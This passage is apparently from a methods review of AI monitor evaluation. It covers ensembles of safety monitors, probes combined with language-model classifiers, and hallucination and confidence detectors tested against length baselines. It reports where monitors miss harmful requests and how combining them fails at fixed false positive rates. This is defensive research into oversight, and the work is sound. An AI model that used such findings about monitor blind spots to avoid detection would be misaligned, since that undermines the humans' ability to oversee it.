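Here d(i) is how easy the case is to detect, λ_m is how closely the monitor tracks that, and e_m(i) is the monitor's own error. For each pair of monitors, the average score of the other 22 estimates d(i). Two monitors can correlate because both track detectability (the signal part of the correlation) or because they make similar errors (the error part). Across the 276 pairs, the signal part had a rank correlation of −0.25 with the gain and the error part had one of +0.26, so their effects nearly cancel in the total correlation.

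In seven of Jha's eight evaluations, the signs were the same and the total was closer to zero than either part. The evaluations share monitors, and some also share cases, so they are far from independent. The split also depends on having good monitors in the pool. When Jha estimated detectability from only the weaker half of the monitors, the relation between the signal part and skill reversed.

The +0.26 seems odd because averaging should help most when errors are unrelated. Jha declines to infer a cause from either sign. One likely reason is that averaging usually did harm in this pool, where the mean gain was negative in every quartile of skill. An exact copy of the better member would have had a gain of zero, which is above average here, so similar monitors may have higher gains because averaging them does less harm.

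The normal model shows why correlation on its own predicts so little. If two scores have separations d₁ and d₂ and a correlation of ρ within each class, their average has a separation of

(d₁ + d₂)/√(2 + 2ρ).

Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.5 and the first monitor has a separation of 2, which gives an AUC of 0.921. Averaging it with an equally good monitor raises the AUC to 0.949, but averaging it with a monitor whose separation is 1 lowers it to 0.890. At this correlation, the average beats the stronger monitor alone only if the weaker one has at least 73% of the stronger one's separation.

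### Stronger members and smaller gains

The ensemble gains Jha measured fell as the members improved. From the least skilled quartile to the most skilled, the mean gain fell from −0.013 to −0.175 for pairs and from −0.032 to −0.287 for groups of three. Jha concludes that ensembles help less as monitors get better, but notes that part of the decline is mechanical, because gain is measured against the best member, which is stronger in a strong pair.

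The make-up of the pool probably accounts for much of the rest. Two monitors scored about 0.8, but 14 of those that beat chance scored between 0.036 and 0.193. Most pairs with a high average skill therefore combine a strong monitor with a much weaker one, and plain averaging hurts these pairs most. A fitted stack would avoid most of that loss. The decline is therefore good evidence against averaging a strong monitor with whatever else is available, but weak evidence that strong monitors add nothing to each other. The best pair scored 0.808, compared with 0.803 for the best single monitor. Jha rightly treats that margin as noise, because the pair was the best of 276 and was chosen on the test data.

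Choosing members by correlation also failed on new data. Jha scored ensembles by their members' skill minus a penalty for correlation between them, chose the highest-scoring one on one evaluation and tested it on another. With no penalty or a moderate one, the chosen group of three had a partial AUC of 0.723. With a heavy penalty this fell to 0.440, and choosing purely for low correlation gave 0.068, close to chance. The most skilled single monitor scored 0.733. Penalizing only the error part of the correlation did no better.

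Here too, the measured gain depends on the comparator. Among ensembles built from six differently worded prompts for one model, the best had a partial AUC of 0.226, which is 52% above the standard prompt's 0.149 but slightly below the best single prompt's 0.228. Jha reuses data from Koran and colleagues, who had reported clear gains from ensembles over a single baseline monitor. The two sets of results are compatible once both use the same reference point.

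### A result that two more monitors overturned

Jha found that, among 22 monitors, models from the same family (the same pretraining origin) correlated more with each other than with models from other families. The difference was 0.104 (p = 0.037), and Jha wrote it up as a real effect. Adding two monitors reduced the difference to 0.064 (p = 0.18).

The correlation within families barely changed, from 0.247 to 0.232, while the correlation across families rose from 0.142 to 0.168. One of the new monitors was fairly strong (0.407) and came from a family whose existing members were all near chance. Skilled monitors tend to correlate with the rest of the pool, so adding this one raised the correlation across families. Some of the original difference between the two correlations therefore reflected which families happened to contain the good monitors.

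The two estimates are fairly close, and chance could produce a change from p = 0.037 to p = 0.18. The 276 pairs can establish little because they come from only 24 monitors. Jha's p-values allow for this by shuffling family labels among the monitors. In a separate test of whether a partner from a different family improves detection, an interval that treated the pairs as independent excluded zero, but the shuffling test gave p = 0.13.

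### Pairs of safety monitors at the same false positive rate

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested the either-flags rule on all 21 pairs of seven monitors, both at the monitors' own thresholds and at a fixed false positive rate. Four of the monitors are language models that classify the text of a request, and two are probes on the protected model's activations. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares those activations with activations for known harmful and harmless prompts.

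Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless requests. The table shows how many of 344 harmful requests each pair of monitors missed. The protected model answered all 344 in some form.

| Pair | Better member alone | Either flags, own thresholds | Either flags, 1% in total | Same, if misses were independent | Mean of ranks, 1% in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 108 | 163 | 149 | 133 |
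| Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 121 | 208 | 208 | 172 |
| WildGuard, Qwen3Guard | 177 | 166 | 203 | 180 | 181 |
| Qwen3Guard, linear probe | 245 | 214 | 274 | 269 | 225 |
| Linear probe, attention probe | 259 | 231 | 276 | 261 | 232 |
| Llama Guard 3, gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 144 | 216 | 216 | 305 |

With each monitor at its own threshold, the first pair reduces the misses from 153 to 108. But the pair also flags 1.8% of harmless requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone misses only 116 when allowed to flag the same percentage. The higher false positive rate therefore accounts for 37 of the 45 additional requests that the pair catches.

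Each of the 21 pairs flags when either member does. At a shared rate of 1%, none of them misses fewer than the best single monitor, which misses 153. The closest pair misses 163, with a 95% interval of 145 to 180. All seven monitors together miss 184 at 1%.

Karne points to overlapping misses. Of the 21 pairs, 15 miss more requests than they would if the members' misses were independent, but never by more than 23 requests. Removing this excess would change little, because even with independent misses only one pair would beat the best single monitor, missing 149 requests compared with 153.

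The loss comes mainly from the stricter thresholds. To keep the total false positive rate at 1%, Karne applied the same stricter cutoff to both members, which leaves each with roughly half the false positives. Halving WildGuard's false positive rate from 1% to 0.5% raises its misses from 177 to 221. An evaluator could instead allow the stronger monitor most of the false positives. If the evaluator could set each threshold freely, the pair could always match its better member by switching the other off. A loss under an equal split is therefore not evidence that the second monitor is redundant.

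Averaging the two monitors' ranks works better for 13 of the 21 pairs. Karne compares the averages with the best of all seven monitors, which only the first pair in the table beats. The average beats the better member of its own pair in seven cases. The two members' miss counts differ by at most 25 in those seven pairs and by at least 51 in the 14 pairs where the average loses. The normal model predicts this pattern for averages, and it appears whether or not the members are of different kinds. The largest improvement, from 259 to 232 misses, comes from two probes on the same model's activations.

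These differences are small compared with the sampling error, which is about 17 requests either way for a single pair. The seven wins also involve overlapping sets of monitors. A fitted stack would be a fairer test for the 14 pairs with unequal members.

### Probes combined with language-model monitors

A probe needs almost no extra compute when the protected model has already computed the activations, while a language-model monitor has to process the whole interaction again. Two groups therefore combined them so that the language-model monitor runs on only some cases. Such a combination could be more accurate than either monitor alone, or it could use less compute than the better one without being more accurate.

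In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect interactions that could lead to serious harm. They sent the cases with probe scores nearest the median to a language model and averaged its score with the probe's. For the remaining cases, they used the probe's score alone.

Combining the probe with a language-model monitor gave a higher mean AUC over six test datasets than either alone, for every language model plotted except the strongest. This held even for a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe alone, so a weaker monitor improved a stronger baseline. With the strongest monitor, prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the combination did about as well as the language model alone and used much less compute. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that read every case did no better than a combination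 that used it for only 40% of them.

The gains in accuracy thus appeared where the two members were closer in quality, as in Karne's pairs. But half of the test cases were positive, so the median probe score fell among the doubtful cases. In a deployment where 1% of interactions are positive, the median case would be clearly harmless, and this rule would send the wrong cases to the language model. The comparison also uses AUC, so it does not show whether a combination would beat the best language model at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the best language model caught 55% of positives and the best probe caught 43%.

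*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe's verdict is final when its score is very low or very high. In between, a language model's yes-or-no verdict replaces it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% and the probe had 2.64%, weighted so that flagging an ordinary harmless request counts ten times as much as missing an attack.

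A combination of the probe and Flash that sent about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either alone, and Kramár and colleagues report beating Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its inference cost. The error rose again when more cases went to Flash than in the best combination. If that rise is real, the probe is right about some clear-cut cases that Flash gets wrong, so it has information that Flash's verdict lacks.

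However, the evidence for the lower error is weak. Kramár and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals of most combinations overlap, and they used the test data to choose the best one. They consider this choice harmless because only one parameter varied, but it still slightly favours the combination. The cost saving is far too large for either problem to explain.

Flash also returned only a verdict, so the probe may be adding distinctions that a graded score from Flash would already contain. An evaluator could check this by asking Flash for a probability and measuring how much the probe adds to that.

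## Measurements against length and confidence baselines

Studies of detectors often include a simple baseline, usually response length or some form of the model's own confidence. Some control for the baseline, some add a detector to it, and many only list it beside the detectors. None of the five studies below reports added information in bits, but their published figures often allow a rough calculation of what a detector adds.

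### Length and question type

Wang and Li's logistic model predicted hallucination in their chest X-ray data from length alone with an AUC of 0.843. Adding stated confidence, question type and image complexity raised the AUC to 0.858 under cross-validation. They conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk.

The gain of 0.015 is an ensemble gain that measures what three features add to length. But question type alone predicts hallucination about as well as length does. Averaged over the six models, the hallucination rate was 33.0% for yes-or-no questions, 87.3% for open-ended descriptions and 94.8% for requests for a diagnosis. Ranking outputs by question type therefore gives an AUC of about 0.84.

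Length also adds little to question type. Length has an AUC of 0.789 among requests for a diagnosis and 0.645 among open-ended descriptions, but these two groups contain only about 9% of all pairs of a hallucinated and a clean output. Using length to break ties within them would raise the AUC of question type by about 0.017, to roughly 0.855. This is almost the same as the full model's AUC, so Wang and Li could equally have concluded that question type captures most of the predictable risk.

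The paper also reports length's AUC within each of four groups of images, from normal to complex, where it ranges from 0.765 to 0.798. Image complexity therefore does not explain length's performance, but question type still could, because every image came with all three types of question.

The figure of 0.843 is puzzling because a logistic regression with a single linear term ranks outputs by length, so its AUC should be close to that of length itself, 0.782. Wang and Li may have fitted the logistic models to a subset of the outputs, such as those with a readable confidence, or used a curved function of length. If they used a subset, the comparison with question type above is only approximate.

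### Detectors within fifths of equal length

Agnimo and colleagues also tested detectors within each fifth of the RAGTruth responses by length, where token count is barely better than chance (AUC 0.54 to 0.57). Two detectors based on token probabilities do much better on Mistral 7B's responses, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.75 in every fifth and 0.76 overall. Maximum sequence probability (MSP) is the negative log of the probability the model gave its whole response. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) counts only alternative words that would change the meaning of a claim.

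On the two Llama models, MSP and CCP are near or below chance within the length fifths. MSP's overall AUC on these models still averages about 0.58, and most of that margin above chance must come from length. MSP adds up a penalty for every token, so it rises with length almost automatically.

Agnimo and colleagues did not fit a stack, but the normal model gives a rough estimate of the gain. For Mistral, token count has an AUC of 0.70. If MSP's AUC among responses of equal length is also about 0.70, the best stack has an AUC of about 0.77. Adding MSP to token count would then raise the AUC by about 0.07, while adding token count to MSP would raise it by only about 0.01.

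Another detector, AttentionScore, uses the model's attention weights. For Llama 2 13B, its overall AUC of 0.69 is lower than token count's 0.75, but its AUC within the fifths rises with length from 0.50 to 0.77. It may therefore add a good deal to token count among long responses. The longest fifth probably also has the widest range of lengths, so it would be useful to check token count's own AUC there, which could be higher than its mean over all five fifths.

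### Answers matched on length

Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, controlled for length by matching faithful and unfaithful answers within bins of word count. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question from passages that a search system has found. For each question, they generated a faithful answer normally and an unfaithful one with a deliberate unsupported change, such as a different date.

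After matching, length alone had an AUC between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, so the bins were fine enough to remove nearly all of length's signal. Perplexity had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.91, which length cannot explain. Ansari and Agrahari report length's AUC only after matching, so the gain over length in the unmatched answers is unknown.

Even when matched on length, the two classes also differ in how the answers were produced. The model wrote the faithful answers freely, while the unfaithful ones contain a requested change. Perplexity is high for text the model would not have written by itself, so it may partly be detecting the editing. Adding answers with deliberate changes that the passages do support would test this.

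Perplexity did much worse on answers that nobody had edited. On 875 RAGTruth answers with human labels, its AUC averaged 0.584 over the four models. In another test, Ansari and Agrahari gave the models only the top search result and labeled the errors that arose naturally. Perplexity's AUC was 0.285 for one combination of model and dataset and 0.200 for another, compared with 0.754 and 0.757, respectively, with two passages.

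Perplexity thus changes direction with the number of passages, like the constructed monitor that detected citations. This is probably because a model without the relevant passage answers fluently from memory, so its unsupported answer has low perplexity. The operator knows how many passages the model received, so a stack with an interaction between that number and perplexity could use the reversal. However, the evidence for the reversal is weak, because each of these AUCs comes from 100 answers and the 0.200 depends on only seven supported ones.

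### A detector within length quartiles

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) studies AI agents that call software tools and may invent a parameter, such as a flight date that the user never gave. Its detector, the Latent Critic, is a small set of extra weights that processes the model's internal states while the agent writes a tool call, then names any invented parameter. The paper compares it with a judge, a separate language model of similar size trained on the same examples to read the text.

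| Length of tool call (characters) | Share of calls with an error | AUC, Latent Critic | AUC, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 44.7% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 60.8% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58.4% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 69.7% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh do not report an AUC for length, but the error rates in the table imply an AUC of about 0.59 for length quartile alone. Length is therefore a weak baseline here, and it cannot account for AUCs above 0.95 within quartiles. Length still varies a lot within the longest quartile. In the longest tenth of calls, the Latent Critic's AUC was 0.865, but this group has only 31 calls.

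The Latent Critic has a higher AUC than the judge in every quartile, but the table does not show whether it adds anything to the judge. Stacking the two scores would show that.

The same test is worth running on a baseline that takes less compute, which checks whether a parameter's value appears anywhere in the conversation. This check has an AUC of 0.670. It is imperfect because 51.1% of the invented values also appear somewhere in the conversation, often in connection with something else. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh use the gap between 0.670 and 0.966 to argue that detection requires more than matching words. The gap supports that claim, but it doesn't show how much the Latent Critic would gain from adding the word match.

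### Additions to token probability

Token probabilities are another baseline that takes little compute when the operator has access to them. Ansari and Agrahari fitted a stack that adds three features to perplexity: the mean token probability, the minimum token probability, and the distance in meaning between the answer and the retrieved passages. On the matched answers, three measures of the stack's performance give conflicting results.

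| Measure | Perplexity | Stack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC | 0.867 | 0.862 |
| Mean squared error of the probabilities | 0.187 | 0.150 |
| Median share of errors caught at 95% precision | 36.6% | 29.7% |

The fall in squared error from 0.187 to 0.150 probably reflects a badly fitted comparator. Squared error is a strictly proper loss, so the fall would prove that the new features carry information if the predictors were ideal. But in the normal model with equal classes, a well-fitted predictor with an AUC of 0.867 has a squared error of about 0.15, the same as the stack's. With an error of 0.187, the logistic curve seems to convert perplexity into probabilities poorly. The extra features, two of which summarize the same token probabilities, may only correct the shape of that curve. This would improve the probabilities without improving the ranking, as the table shows.

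On RAGTruth, the stack has an AUC of 0.643, which is 0.059 higher than perplexity's. But the mean token probability alone has an AUC of 0.632, so most of that gain comes from summarizing the same probabilities better. The distance between the answer and the passages has an AUC of only 0.519.

Agnimo and colleagues include a fixed rule of this kind, called CocoaMSP, which multiplies MSP by a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Averaged over three models, CocoaMSP had a higher AUC than MSP on short factual answers (0.73 against 0.71) and long ones (0.61 against 0.56), but a lower AUC on RAGTruth (0.62 against 0.64) and on questions about things that do not exist (0.60 against 0.67). Disagreement between samples may still add information to MSP in the last two cases, because a fitted stack could give it less weight than the fixed product does.

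### Three channels of confidence

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, tested directly whether one confidence signal adds to others. Their scores predict whether a model's answer to an exam question is correct, so a positive case here is a correct answer. They group the evidence into three channels:

- Coverage. A second model, the proposer, lists possible answers without seeing the first model's reasoning. The channel measures how often the correct answer is on these lists, according to a third model that acts as judge.
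- Geometry. A program cuts the first model's written reasoning into overlapping windows of 30 words and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The channel measures how much closer the second-to-last window is to one proposed answer than to the next. It also includes how far five samples of reasoning agree.
- Verbalization. The first model sees its own reasoning again and rates its confidence from 0 to 100.

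The tests covered three sets of questions: GPQA (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical exams) and MMLU-Pro (many subjects). Combining these with three answering models and two proposers gives 18 settings of about 200 questions each. In each setting, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues reduced every channel to one score by cross-fitted logistic regression. They then used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether each channel adds to the other two.

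The last column of the table is an average of differences between the AUCs they report for two channels and for all three.

| Channel | Median AUC alone | Settings where it adds to the other two | Mean AUC gain over the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.72 | 18 of 18 | 0.093 |
| Geometry | 0.66 | 16 of 18 | 0.033 |
| Verbalization | 0.61 | 6 of 18 | 0.003 |

Conditional mutual information and ensemble gain rank the channels in the same order. The gain from verbalization was positive in eight settings, zero in three and negative in seven. It reached 0.05 or 0.06 in two of the positive settings.

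The count for coverage has a serious limitation because computing coverage requires the correct answer, which the judge compares with the proposer's answers. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues describe coverage as a signal of question difficulty, and it may well be one, but a deployed monitor could not compute it in this form. The tests of geometry and verbalization also condition on coverage, so they measure what those channels would add for someone with information that no user would have. The same problem affects the paper's main result, that all three channels together beat a vote among eight sampled answers by a median AUC of 0.075.

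Verbalization adds significantly to the baseline in 6 of the 18 settings, but stated confidence may also add information in the other 12. With 200 questions, half answered correctly, a likelihood-ratio test with one added weight would miss a channel with a within-stratum AUC of 0.58 about 44% of the time. The 18 settings are also not independent. Changing the proposer does not change the answering model's stated confidence, so the tests of verbalization largely repeat nine comparisons. If stated confidence were redundant everywhere, about one test in 18 would reject at the 5% level, compared with the 6 that did, so it probably adds something in at least some settings.

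### The same AUC alone, with different gains

In another analysis, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues added stated confidence to geometry alone, on questions with fixed answer options. This analysis avoids conditioning on coverage. They also split the questions by geometry score into an easy half and a hard half, and reported the AUC of stated confidence in each.

| Questions and model | AUC of stated confidence | Easy half | Hard half | Gain over geometry |
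|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Gemini | 0.751 | 0.389 | 0.727 | 0.002 |
| MedQA, Claude | 0.787 | 0.769 | 0.719 | 0.017 |
| GPQA, Gemini | 0.628 | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.055 |
| GPQA, Claude | 0.580 | 0.558 | 0.565 | 0.006 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini | 0.633 | 0.697 | 0.622 | 0.016 |
| MMLU-Pro, Claude | 0.738 | 0.898 | 0.694 | 0.112 |

Gemini's stated confidence on MedQA has an AUC of 0.751 and a gain of 0.002, while Claude's on MMLU-Pro has a similar AUC, 0.738, but a gain of 0.112. Across all six rows of the table, the rank correlation between AUC and gain is 0.03. Six rows are too few for a firm estimate, but they show no sign that a monitor with a higher standalone AUC adds more to the baseline.

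Boubnovski Martell and colleagues suggest that stated confidence adds most when the model is competent and gives similar ratings each time. Their result for Gemini on MMLU-Pro fits this poorly. Gemini's ratings there were the most stable of all and it was right 80% of the time, but the gain from stated confidence was only 0.016.

Baseline strength is a simpler explanation for the contrast. Geometry had an AUC of 0.82 for Gemini on MedQA in the main experiment. In the normal model, a score with an AUC of 0.751 adds nothing to such a baseline if the two have a correlation of 0.74 within each class. For Claude on MMLU-Pro, geometry had AUCs of only 0.62 to 0.64 in three related tests. If it was equally weak here, adding the gain of 0.112 gives about 0.74, the AUC of stated confidence alone. The gain would then support replacing geometry with stated confidence rather than running both.

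In the hard half of MedQA, Gemini's stated confidence has an AUC of 0.727, but this may overstate what it adds to geometry, because two halves are very coarse strata. In the earlier example with evenly spread baseline scores, an exact copy of the baseline has an AUC of 0.722 in each half. Geometry's own AUC in each half would show how much of the 0.727 reflects information beyond geometry, but Boubnovski Martell and colleagues do not report it. The AUC of 0.389 in the easy half is also doubtful, because that half probably contains few wrong answers.

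The direction of the comparison also matters in their main experiment, which combined geometry with four other features, most of which measure agreement between answers. For Gemini on MedQA, adding geometry to the other four raised the AUC from 0.577 to 0.826, while adding the other four to geometry raised it only from 0.821 to 0.826. Both differences are ensemble gains, and the first is large mainly because the four features are weak. In the other three combinations of model and question set, adding the four features to geometry lowered the AUC slightly.

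Length does not seem to explain geometry's performance. When Boubnovski Martell and colleagues removed the part of the score that length predicts, the AUC changed by at most 0.008. This rules out a simple dependence on length but not a more complicated one.

### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

Most of these gains are measured in AUC, but Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also report the share of errors caught at fixed false positive rates. The Latent Critic's AUC is 0.966, which is 0.051 higher than the judge's 0.915. At a false positive rate of 10%, the Latent Critic catches 97.2% of calls with invented parameters and the judge catches 70.8%. At 1%, the Latent Critic catches 38.7% and the judge 28.3%.

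The Latent Critic's AUC fell from 0.966 on the original test set to 0.925 on an unfamiliar collection of tools. Detection at a 10% false positive rate fell from 97.2% to 80.6%, while detection at a 1% rate stayed at 38.9%. The figures at 1% are imprecise because the original test set has about 197 negatives, so a 1% rate allows only two false alarms.

Gao's measurements show a similar gap. Two joint monitors, which combine more than one source of evidence, had AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935. With thresholds fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms, the first detected 64% of the positives and the second 72%, so the monitor with the higher AUC detected a smaller share. The normal model would predict about 78% and 69% from the same AUCs.

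Locking the threshold makes the test more realistic than reading a detection rate off the ROC curve of the test data. If all scores are a little lower on new cases than on the cases used to set the threshold, the AUC does not change, but the monitor raises fewer alarms. Gao also found that one change to a monitor improved the alarm policy, the rule that decides when to alert someone, but lowered the AUC, so a developer who selected changes by AUC would have rejected it.

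### Designs that could have shown redundancy

| Study | Baseline | What the design can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li | Length | Whether three other features add to length | The gain from adding length to question type |
| Agnimo and colleagues | Length | Whether a detector works among responses of similar length | A stack with length |
| Ansari and Agrahari | Length | Whether perplexity works after matching | The gain in unmatched answers |
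| Vijayvargiya and Lokesh | Length | Whether the detector works within length quartiles | Length's own AUC in each quartile; a stack with the judge |
| Boubnovski Martell and colleagues | Other confidence signals | Whether each signal adds to the rest | Intervals for the gain from each signal |

All four length designs could have exposed a detector whose score only reflects length. Such a detector would have added nothing to Wang and Li's length model, and its AUC would have been near 0.5 within the length groups or after matching. Agnimo and colleagues found this pattern for MSP and CCP on the Llama models. But as the constructed cases showed, an AUC near 0.5 only suggests that a detector adds nothing to length.

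These designs could not have revealed that one detector repeats another. The Latent Critic could be largely redundant given the judge without changing any figure in its length table. Only Boubnovski Martell and colleagues tested for this kind of overlap, and their test can reject redundancy much more easily than confirm it. To support a claim that stated confidence adds nothing in a given setting, they would need an interval for its gain that excludes any useful amount, which would take far more than 200 questions.
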